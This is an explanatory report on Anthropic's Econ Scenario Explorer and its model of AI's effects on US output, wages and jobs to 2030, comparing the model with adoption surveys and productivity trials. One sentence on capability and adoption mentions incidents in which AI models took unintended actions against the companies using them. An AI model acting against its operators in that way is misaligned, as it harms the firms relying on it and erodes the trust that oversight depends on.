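# Anthropic's Econ Scenario Explorer: testing assumptions about AI and the US economy to 2030

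## What the tool is and what it asks

The Econ Scenario Explorer is a web tool that calculates what a person's expectations of AI would mean for the US economy. The user answers five questions: what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it will make them, and how long people who lose their jobs to it will need to find new ones. The explorer uses the answers to calculate the state of the economy in 2030, including total output, the movement of workers out of the occupations AI affects, wages, unemployment, and the labor share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released version 1.0 on 9 September 2026.

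*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a technical report of about fifty pages, sets out the model behind the explorer. Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's studies of the economics of transformative AI, wrote it with Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Sacher and Kyle Turman built the explorer. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the Anthropic Institute, set the project's direction.

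Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the tool models, so outside review matters. On the explorer's page, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic thanks eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, for comments on an early draft. Their comments led to at least two changes in the model, which now allows AI to raise the return to capital and allows wages in the occupations AI affects most to diverge from wages elsewhere. Anthropic did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

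Scott Horsley covered the release the same day in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact...* (2026). He presented the explorer as a way for people to test their own assumptions, with outcomes ranging from a slight rise in growth that workers hardly notice to one in which GDP soars while nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of those find new ones. Horsley also reported that the model's creators do not say which outcome is more likely, and that AI experts generally expect the technology to spread faster than economists do. Clark took a position between the two groups, expecting AI itself to improve very fast but to spread through the economy "more slowly". Extreme growth would bring in a lot of tax revenue, and Clark advised that "policymakers should get ready to spend."

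In *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) connected the release with a call that economists had made in July. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* includes the text of that statement, "We Must Act Now", which Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organized with other economists who study AI. More than 200 people had signed when it appeared, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the number soon approached 2,000. The signatories wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to understand the economics of transformative AI and to build institutions to steer it. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. Acemoglu, who had signed, defended steering as the first priority. The explorer addresses the call for understanding, which is less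 contentious than the call for steering.

### The five questions

Each question on the explorer's page fixes one quantity in the model.

| Heading | Question | What the answer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What tasks can AI do? | The share of the economy's labor tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect |
| Adoption | How much do people use AI? | How often people actually use AI when they do those tasks |
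| Autonomy | How much does AI do by itself? | The share of AI's work that it does outright instead of helping a worker |
| Productivity | How much more productive does AI make people? | How far the cost of a piece of work falls when AI is used on it |
| Adjustment | How long does it take people to find a new job? | How well a job search works outside one's old group of occupations |

Capabilities and adoption are separate questions because, as Korinek pointed out to NPR, even AI that can do amazing things has no economic effect if nobody uses it.

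According to Korinek and colleagues, users can set more than these five, including quantities that usually stay in the background. Among them are how much new human work appears for each unit of work AI takes over, how fast growing occupations advertise jobs, how sticky knowledge workers' wages are, and how easily the economy adds capital such as computers and buildings. In the extreme scenario, changing only how easily the economy adds capital can turn a rise in the average wage into a fall, so two people who give the same five answers may get different results.

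### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. US GDP now exceeds $30 trillion. Productivity is the output from a given amount of input, such as an hour of work or a dollar of cost. In the model, AI affects the economy mainly by making particular tasks cheaper and by moving some of them from workers to machines.

Anthropic describes every job as a bundle of tasks, using the lists that the US Department of Labor keeps for each occupation. In its example, AI changes a nurse's job but doesn't eliminate it. The nurse does rounds, draws blood, triages incoming patients, charts their vital signs and orders supplies for the ward. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions or plan the shift's care, which economists call augmentation. It may also chart the vital signs or order the supplies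 without a nurse, which is automation. And it may create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients.

The model divides tasks into task instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is a task instance. AI spreads instance by instance, so at any given moment lawyers review some contracts with AI and others without it. People can therefore still do most of a task without AI even when AI is well able to do it.

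The tool divides workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, whom the technical report calls cognitive workers, have management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up 62.4 percent of US employment. The second group is everyone else, including construction workers, cooks, drivers and home health aides. In the model, AI affects only the tasks of knowledge workers, but it affects other workers indirectly by changing the demand for their work and bringing in people looking for new jobs.

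This division is rough. Korinek and colleagues count healthcare practitioners as knowledge workers, and registered nurses are healthcare practitioners in the official classification they use. But Anthropic's page gives nursing and electrical work as examples of jobs that displaced coders might move into because AI affects them less. In the model, a coder who becomes a registered nurse stays in the same group. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that any two-way split is a simplification, since many other occupations also involve some cognitive work.

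The split also explains why figures for the same scenario can look inconsistent. The explorer's page often gives shares of knowledge work, while the technical report gives shares of all work. Knowledge work is a little over three fifths of the total, so AI that can handle "half of all knowledge work" can handle about 30 percent of the economy's tasks.

### The economy without AI

Most of the explorer's results are comparisons with a hypothetical economy that never gets AI. On this no-AI path, output per worker grows by 1.67 percent a year and the labor force by 0.33 percent, so GDP grows by 2 percent. Unemployment stays at 3.8 percent and workers keep receiving 60 percent of national income. The path branches off from the real economy in 2024, which Korinek and colleagues treat as the last year before the use of large language models spread. By 2030, GDP on this path reaches about $33.5 trillion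 at 2025 prices. A GDP gain of 8.3 percent in the explorer is measured against that figure, not today's GDP. Similarly, when NPR says that GDP in the extreme case grows at more than seven times its current pace, the current pace is the model's 2 percent.

In the substantial scenario, knowledge workers earn between 5 and 6 percent more at the start of 2030 than in mid-2026, after inflation. Without AI, their wages would have risen by nearly 6 percent, so AI leaves them 0.3 percent lower than they would have been. Readers can easily misread the tool's results, especially this one, because Anthropic's page describes these wages as essentially flat and Nolan wrote that they stall. The wages are flat only relative to the no-AI path.

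### Gains in logarithms

The technical report gives the productivity gain on each task instance as a natural logarithm. A gain of 0.45 means that a dollar buys e^0.45, or about 1.57, times as much of the work as before. That is about 57 percent more output per dollar, or a cost per unit of output about 36 percent lower. A gain of 0.30 means about 35 percent more output per dollar, and a gain of 0.80 means a little more than double the output.

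The advantage of logarithms is that successive gains add up. Doing a job in half the time is a gain of 0.69, and halving the time again brings the total to 1.39, which is twice 0.69 apart from rounding. Percentage gains don't add up in this way, since the first halving raises output per hour by 100 percent and the two together raise it by 300 percent. For small changes the two scales nearly agree, so a logarithmic gain of 0.05 is about 5 percent.

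### Scenarios and forecasts

Unlike a forecast, a scenario describes only what would happen if certain assumptions held, so someone can accept it while thinking the assumptions absurd. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Retellings easily omit the assumptions. The full headline of Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* says that the economy gets 32 percent richer while workers get left behind. This is the extreme scenario presented without its assumptions, although the article itself insists that Anthropic is not predicting this outcome.

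In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), McCrory argues for this approach by saying that scenarios let people plan and that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize." That seems fair, but a scenario's numbers can turn out wrong either because the assumptions fail or because the model draws the wrong consequences from assumptions that hold. Users who doubt the assumptions can change their answers and look at the new results, but doing so doesn't help if they doubt the model.

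The explorer comes with three scenarios already filled in:

- In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did, and its effects arrive gradually enough to be hard to see in national statistics.
- In the substantial scenario, AI can do about half of all knowledge work by 2030, most of it without a worker's help, but people still do most knowledge work without AI.
- In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work, spreads quickly, rarely needs a worker alongside it and creates essentially no new tasks for people, an outcome that Anthropic thinks would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

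All three scenarios start from the same figures for AI's reach and use in mid-2026. AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and people used it for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all the work people did before AI. The productivity gain already differs at the start, from 0.30 in the modest scenario to 0.45 in the extreme one.

"2030" means January 2030, three and a half years after those readings, so a growth rate for 2030 covers calendar year 2029. Anyone who reads "by 2030" as "by the end of 2030" should probably lower their answers somewhat, because the model applies them almost a year earlier.

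Almost all of the divergence between the three paths comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities grow, how fast the technology spreads and how large the productivity gains are. These are inputs to the model, and they could begin to separate the scenarios well before GDP or unemployment does.

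## What AI can do and how much it is used

The answers to the explorer's first two questions determine how much of the economy's work involves AI in 2030. Capability, which Korinek and colleagues write as m, is the share of the economy's labor tasks that AI can affect. Each task counts in proportion to the wages employers paid for it before AI, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts more than an hour of a receptionist's. Adoption, or d, is the share of instances of those tasks done with AI. If AI can review contracts and law firms use it on four contracts in ten, adoption for that task is 40 percent. The model's d is the average over all the tasks AI can affect, again weighted by wages.

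In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks in 2030 and people use it on 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, so 12 percent of all task instances are done with AI (0.30 × 0.40). In the extreme scenario, those shares are 50 percent and 60 percent, so 30 percent of all task instances are done with AI.

The model needs only this product, because AI lowers the cost of a task only where people use it. In every equation for output, wages and jobs, m and d therefore appear multiplied together. To a first approximation, for example, the rise in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, is

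0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is the labor share and a is the productivity gain on each instance done with AI.

People with quite different expectations can therefore arrive at the same share. Someone who thinks AI will barely improve (m = 0.20) but that most people will learn to use it (d = 0.60) gets 12 percent, the same as in the substantial scenario. The share differs only slightly in earlier years. At the start of 2029, it would be 7.6 percent under this person's assumptions and 7.1 percent in the substantial scenario.

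### Half of knowledge work

Dividing a share of all work by 0.624, knowledge workers' share of employment, converts it into a share of knowledge work.

| | AI can affect: all work | AI can affect: knowledge work | Adoption | Done with AI: all work | Done with AI: knowledge work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 22% | 10% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Modest, 2030 | 20% | 32% | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| Substantial, 2030 | 30% | 48% | 40% | 12% | 19% |
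| Extreme, 2030 | 50% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 48% |

Two figures in this table are close to half of knowledge work and are easy to confuse. On its page for the explorer, Anthropic describes AI in the substantial scenario as "capable of doing half of all knowledge work by 2030". That refers to the 48 percent of knowledge work AI could affect, while people and firms use AI for about a fifth. They use it for nearly half only in the extreme scenario, where AI could affect four fifths.

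Anthropic adds that most knowledge work in the substantial scenario still happens without AI. Nolan's summary weakens this qualification by saying that AI "can do half of all knowledge work" and is "not yet used for all of it". With adoption at 40 percent, people use AI for less than half of what it could do. Axios avoids the problem by giving only the shares of work done with AI: 4 percent, 12 percent and nearly a third.

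### Where the starting values come from

The starting values that the scenarios share, 0.14 for capability and 0.10 for adoption, are both rough, for different reasons.

The 0.14 comes from a measure that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built from records of how people use Claude. For each occupation, they calculated the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly at work. Use counts for half when Claude only assists. The average is 0.22 among knowledge workers, 0.01 among everyone else and 0.14 overall. Korinek and colleagues call the figure conservative, because tasks with little use count as zero and the data are from late 2025. The measure also leaves out use of other AI assistants.

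A more basic difficulty is that this measures use. A task that AI could do well but that few people have tried with Claude adds nothing to it. The values for 2030 come from ratings of what AI could feasibly do, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Korinek and colleagues took 0.2 from the low end of those ratings, 0.3 from the middle and 0.5 from near the high end. So part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.30 may reflect a change from counting what people do with AI to counting what they could do with it, rather than progress in AI.

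The adoption value of 0.10 is a judgment based on US Census Bureau surveys of firms. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, and those firms accounted for 32 percent of employees. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower value because a firm that uses AI typically uses it for a few tasks, and only some of the time.

Errors in these starting values affect only the path to 2030, because the user sets the 2030 values directly. If adoption in mid-2026 were really 20 percent, the substantial scenario would still reach 12 percent of all work in 2030. The share at the start of 2029 would be 8.3 percent instead of 7.1, so less of the increase would fall in the final year and growth in that year would be lower. The starting values matter more for working out which path the economy is on.

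### The S-shaped paths

Between mid-2026 and 2030, capability and adoption each follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. For capability the formula is

m(t) = M / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

M is the curve's ceiling, t₀ is the date when the curve is halfway to that ceiling, and κ sets its steepness. The ceiling is 0.624 for capability, which is all knowledge work, and 1 for adoption, which is every instance. In the model, AI can eventually do all knowledge work in every scenario, and the scenarios differ only in how far along the curve the economy is by 2030.

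Two points on the curve and its ceiling are enough to fix its steepness. With three and a half years between mid-2026 and January 2030,

κ = (1/3.5) × ln[ (M − m₂₀₂₆)/m₂₀₂₆ × m₂₀₃₀/(M − m₂₀₃₀) ]

For capability in the substantial scenario, the expression in square brackets is (0.484/0.14) × (0.30/0.324), or about 3.2. Its natural logarithm is 1.16, and dividing by 3.5 gives κ = 0.33 a year. For capability, κ is 0.14 in the modest scenario and 0.75 in the extreme one. For adoption, the corresponding values are 0.23 in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 0.74 in the extreme one.

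Multiplying the two curves gives the share of all work done with AI at the start of each year.

| Start of | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

AI's share of work starts at 1.4 percent in both the modest and extreme scenarios. At first it doubles about every seven months in the extreme scenario, every year in the substantial one and every 26 months in the modest one. The modest and extreme scenarios are one percentage point apart at the start of 2027 and 26 points apart by 2030. A 2.6 percent share of work is too small to move GDP much, even when it is growing fast, so the scenarios look alike in national statistics early on, when their growth rates already differ by a factor of four.

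In the substantial scenario, neither curve has reached its halfway point by January 2030, when the explorer's projections end. The rapid part of the change is only beginning at that point.

### Evidence on capability

Nobody measures m directly. The best-known gauge of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

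METR's latest results came out in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. They added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

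The trend is more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were systematically too long or too short.

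This trend can't be converted into a value of m. A time horizon measures how long a task AI can manage, while m measures how much of the country's paid work AI can affect. Much of that work consists of short tasks in fields far from software. The horizon would also grow several hundredfold if it kept doubling every four months until January 2030, whereas m can rise at most about four and a half times, from 0.14 to its ceiling.

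AI is also worse at work that calls for judgment than at work a computer can check. Newsroom America describes two tests of judgment from the same METR update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much management and professional work is closer to these tests than to programming.

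Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Naam compared the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside each company with the length implied by METR's trend and the models' benchmark scores. The implied length was 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a model's time horizon as the length of assignment an office could give it. The gap doesn't show that capability has stalled, because a method that overstates task length by a constant factor would still get the rate of improvement right. However, Naam argues that the gap is widening.

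Even so, the modest scenario's capability value looks low. In that scenario, AI's reach grows by less than half in three and a half years, from a starting value that Korinek and colleagues themselves call conservative.

### Firms, workers and task instances

Figures on AI adoption seem to contradict one another. The longest official series comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms told the bureau they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The figure jumped to about 18 percent in November 2025 because the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy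 Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the same survey by firm size and found much higher use among large firms, at 40.7 percent for those with at least 250 employees.

Ramp, which provides business cards and handles invoices, publishes a figure more than twice as high as the Census one. Nolan reported that Ramp's index of businesses that pay for AI stood at 56.1 percent in August, up 0.4 points in a month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also puts the share of "all businesses" paying for AI in September at more than half, apparently from Ramp's data. But Ramp's data covers only its own customers, who may not be representative of American businesses as a whole. Korinek and colleagues also cite research by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, who found that workers in 23 percent of firms used generative AI for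 their own tasks in late 2025.

None of these figures measures adoption as the model defines it (d). The Census survey counts a firm as a user whether one employee tried a chatbot last week or the whole staff works with AI all day. Suppose that firms with 40 percent of all workers use AI, half of their workers use it, and those workers use it half the times they do a task it suits. Adoption is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

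*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the gap can be between how many people use AI and how much they use it. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That is just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week, which is of the same order as the model's starting assumption that about 2 percent of knowledge work is done with AI. However, executives aren't typical workers, and the share of hours spent with AI is not the same as the share of tasks done with it.

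The surveys may be more useful for estimating how fast AI use is growing. The formula for κ works on any two readings. The rise in the Census figure from 17.3 to 24.6 percent implies a κ of about 0.5 a year, as does the earlier rise from 3.7 to 10 percent. The substantial scenario uses almost the same value, 0.51. Ramp's single month of data implies about 0.2, close to the modest scenario's 0.23. These estimates are hints at best, because the number of firms using AI and the use within each firm can grow at different rates. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that companies are consuming more tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Nolan also reported that growth in the number of adopters is slowing. If so, counts of firms could understate how fast d is rising.

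### How fast AI will spread

Clark thinks AI will improve very fast but spread more slowly. None of the three built-in scenarios represents this view, because capability and adoption rise together from each scenario to the next. Users can easily enter it in the explorer themselves, although Clark gave NPR no values for it. Combining the extreme scenario's capability with the modest scenario's adoption gives 0.50 × 0.20, or 10 percent of all work, which is less than in the substantial scenario. Using the substantial scenario's adoption instead gives 20 percent.

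The historical evidence mostly supports Clark's view. Korinek and colleagues cite research, going back to Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, which found that even plainly useful technologies took years or decades to spread. The economist Ben Moll, who wrote the essay with Alex Imas that Nolan describes, lists much faster spread than in the past as one condition for explosive growth. He suspects that AI insiders extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy, and compares them with the industry insiders who misjudged Germany's gas crisis in 2022.

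The unusually quick uptake of chatbots is evidence for faster adoption. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their adoption values, even the extreme scenario's 0.60, imply that AI will spread more slowly than large language models recently have.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. Trying a chatbot takes a few minutes and costs little or nothing, while using AI for a large share of a company's work means reorganizing the company. McCrory made this point at Harvard in September, according to Zhao Ying's (赵颖) Chinese-language account of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. He argued that large firms, which keep their data behind internal barriers, will get little from AI until they invest in reorganizing that data and giving AI the context it needs. Firms therefore bear the costs well before they see the gains. Since d counts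 task instances, how slowly companies have reorganized in the past seems a better guide to it than how many people have opened a chatbot.

### Whether the two can move separately

The explorer lets users set capability and adoption independently, and no equation in the model connects them. This separation is fine for bookkeeping, but in reality capability and adoption affect each other.

The most obvious link between capability and adoption is that people use better tools more. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, and one that could navigate a company's files on its own would reduce the investment McCrory described. On this view, adoption is less likely to stay low as AI improves.

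Capability can also hold adoption back, because only fairly capable systems can take unintended actions against companies. Nolan suggests that such incidents, involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI, have damaged trust and could slow adoption.

Faster growth in capability also pulls adoption down, because adoption is averaged over all the tasks AI can affect, and tasks that have only just come within reach start with almost no use. In the extreme scenario, capability rises from 14 to 50 percent of all work, a gain of 36 points, about 9 of which come only during 2029. Even if people used AI for every instance of the tasks in the original 14 percent, they would have to use it for 44 percent of the instances of the newer tasks to reach 30 percent of all work. By comparison, adoption stood at 10 percent in mid-2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch.

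The extreme scenario's 60 percent adoption is therefore a stronger assumption than it would be if AI capability stayed the same. A user who raises the capability setting should also reconsider the adoption setting, because the same percentage then applies to a set of tasks that includes many people have not yet had time to hand to AI.

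## How much more productive AI makes each task

Besides capability and adoption, AI's effect on output depends on the productivity gain, a, which measures how far the cost of a task instance falls when people use AI for it. Suppose a contract review takes $100 of a lawyer's time without AI. With AI, it takes $60 of the lawyer's time, including time spent checking the AI's work, and $4 of computing, so the cost falls to 64 percent of its old level. The gain is the natural logarithm of 1/0.64, or about 0.45.

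| Scenario | Gain, mid-2026 | Gain, 2030 | Output per dollar, 2030 | Cost per unit, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 35% higher | 26% lower |
| Substantial | 0.35 | 0.45 | 57% higher | 36% lower |
| Extreme | 0.45 | 0.80 | 123% higher | 55% lower |

The gain follows a straight line between the two dates. In the modest scenario that line is flat, so the saving on a typical task stays at its mid-2026 level despite three and a half years of better AI.

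### From one task to the whole economy

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, converts savings on individual tasks into a gain for the economy. When something becomes cheaper to produce, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage saving multiplied by that item's share of all spending. If contract review makes up 1 percent of spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce everything it did before with 0.1 percent fewer resources. Applying the theorem doesn't require knowing how the economy's tasks fit together, but it is exact only for small changes and assumes an efficient economy in which prices reflect costs.

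The formula 0.6 × m × d × a is this theorem applied to AI. Labor accounts for 60 percent of spending, so the 12 percent of labor tasks that people do with AI in the substantial scenario account for 7.2 percent of it. The cost of each falls by 0.45 in logarithms, which gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or a rise in TFP of about 3 percent.

The automation share is not part of this calculation. A firm that saves $36 on a $100 contract review has $36 to spend on something else, whether a lawyer worked faster with AI or software did the review alone. The savings are equal partly by assumption, because Korinek and colleagues give both kinds of use the same gain. A user who expects full automation to save more than assistance has to raise the gain as well as the automation share. The split between automation and assistance affects who receives the savings and how much capital the economy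 needs, so it changes GDP but not TFP.

### Why very cheap tasks help less

The simple formula treats each task's share of spending as fixed, but the share changes when the task becomes cheaper, by an amount that depends on the elasticity across tasks, σ. At the model's value of 0.5, people buy only about 5 percent more of a task that becomes 10 percent cheaper, so they spend less on it in total. A law firm with cheap contract reviews has a limited number of contracts to review, and it still needs people to meet clients and appear in court. As the tasks AI does become a smaller share of spending, each further saving on them is worth less to the economy.

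This effect is small in the substantial scenario, where the simple formula gives a TFP gain of 0.032 and the exact one gives 0.029. In the extreme scenario, they give 0.144 and 0.122. Even if AI did its 12 percent of tasks in the substantial scenario at no cost, TFP would rise by only 16 percent, because the economy would still have to pay for all the other tasks. At a σ of 1, spending shares would stay fixed, the simple formula would be exact, and the TFP gain would have no upper limit.

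The evidence for 0.5 is limited. Korinek and colleagues took the value from work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who relied on Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above it. Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors, has used an even lower value in work with Christopher Tonetti. The choice of value has little effect on TFP when gains are moderate, but the effect increases as the gain and AI's share of work grow.

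### From productivity to GDP

In the substantial scenario, TFP ends up 3.1 percent above the no-AI path and GDP ends up 8.3 percent above it. Faster research contributes about a tenth of a point of the TFP gain. Growth accounting, a standard way of splitting output growth into its sources, explains most of the gap between the two figures. In logarithms, the change in GDP is the change in TFP, plus the change in capital times capital's share of income, plus the change in employment times labor's share.

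The capital stock in the substantial scenario is 13.8 percent larger than without AI, or 0.129 in logarithms. Capital's share of income averages about 0.42 over the period, so the extra capital contributes 0.42 × 0.129, or 0.054. Unemployment is 4.6 percent instead of 3.8, so about 0.8 percent fewer people work. That subtracts 0.58 × 0.008, or 0.005.

| Contribution to GDP, in logarithms | Substantial | Extreme |
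|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.031 | 0.126 |
| More capital | 0.054 | 0.212 |
| Fewer people at work | −0.005 | −0.046 |
| Sum | 0.080 | 0.292 |
| Sum as a percentage | 8.3% | 34% |
| GDP gain in the model | 8.3% | 32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13.4 percent and capital by 56.3 percent, while 8.4 percent fewer people work. Adding up the contributions of these changes slightly overstates the change in output, because the method is only approximate for changes this large and leaves out the output lost when workers are slow to move to the occupations where they would now produce the most.

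About two thirds of the GDP gain in the substantial scenario, and nearly three quarters in the extreme one, comes from additional capital, such as the computers that do the automated work. Someone who accepts every assumption about AI but doubts that the economy can build that much capital so quickly should expect a much smaller rise in GDP.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, points out that when output rises because the economy has invested more, the investment comes out of consumption. The extra GDP is then not an additional gain in welfare, so TFP is a better measure of how much people benefit.

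### Acemoglu's smaller estimate

Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

The first is the share of the economy's work that AI affects. Using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, Acemoglu found that AI could affect 20 percent of US labor tasks, weighted by pay. A study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues suggested that firms could profitably use AI for 23 percent of such tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of all work.

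The second part is the saving on that work. Acemoglu averaged the results of two trials to get a 27 percent saving in labor costs, then multiplied this by labor's share of costs in the affected industries, 0.535, to get a 14.4 percent saving in total costs. The result is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.0066. If the capital stock grows in proportion, GDP rises by 1.16 percent over the decade.

Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as bookkeeping, have a clear measure of success. In hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or deciding whom to hire, the right answer depends on context and the result is difficult to score. Acemoglu classed about 27 percent of the affected work as hard and assumed that AI would save only 7 percent of its labor cost, a figure Acemoglu makes clear is a guess. It is half the saving in the less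 favorable of the two trials, and using it lowers the TFP gain to 0.53 percent.

The substantial scenario's TFP gain is about five times Acemoglu's, mostly because AI is used for 12 percent of work rather than 4.6 percent. The modest scenario nearly matches Acemoglu's estimate. It has AI doing 4 percent of all work at a gain of 0.30, and Acemoglu's 27 percent saving is equivalent to a gain of 0.31. The main difference is that the modest scenario reaches its gain by January 2030, while Acemoglu allows a decade.

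The 23 percent figure is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It was estimated for a different technology, and Acemoglu acknowledges that applying it to language models is "not an innocuous step". The savings come from trials of AI systems that are now several generations old. Both limitations are reasons to expect more than 0.66 percent, though Acemoglu's point about hard tasks still applies.

### What trials have found

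Acemoglu describes three early trials, whose results seem to depend heavily on the setting. Sida Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8 percent faster. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave white-collar workers writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, and those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster and wrote better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave some of its customer service agents an AI assistant before others, and those with the assistant resolved problems about 14 percent faster. The weaker performers benefited most in all three trials, and the best fifth of the customer service agents didn't benefit at all.

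Only the customer service study took place in a working business, and it found the smallest gain, about 0.15 in logarithms. Korinek and colleagues cite it as a basis for their mid-2026 values of 0.30 to 0.45, along with evidence from frontier firms, including a study of work at Anthropic. Their values are two to three times as high as the customer service result. Better AI since then could justify the difference, but the newer trials don't clearly show that it does.

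Programming has the most discouraging results. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected it to speed up their work, Fortune reported.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced time per task by 18 percent for the ten original developers who took part again and by 4 percent for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the first group and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the second. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent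 of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

A trial outside programming, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), had participants make a fixed series of design edits to a social media app. Among those who finished, AI reduced the time taken by 20 percent. Most of the saving came from product managers, and professional designers alone had no statistically significant saving. This fits the pattern of the early trials, in which AI helped people most at work they were less good at. The average gain therefore depends on who does the work, and in most companies specialists do most of the work in their field.

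The highest estimate comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which used a different method. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80 percent, to a fifth of the original, which is a gain of 1.6.

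| Evidence | Work | Time with AI | Gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One programming task | 56% less | 0.82 |
| Noy and Zhang | Short writing tasks | 40% less | 0.51 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer service | 14% less | 0.15 |
| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own projects | 19% more | −0.17 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Developers' own projects | 18% less | 0.20 |
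| METR, late 2025, new recruits | Developers' own projects | 4% less | 0.04 |
| *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* | Edits to an app design | 20% less | 0.22 |
| Tamkin and McCrory | Conversations with Claude | 80% less | 1.6 |

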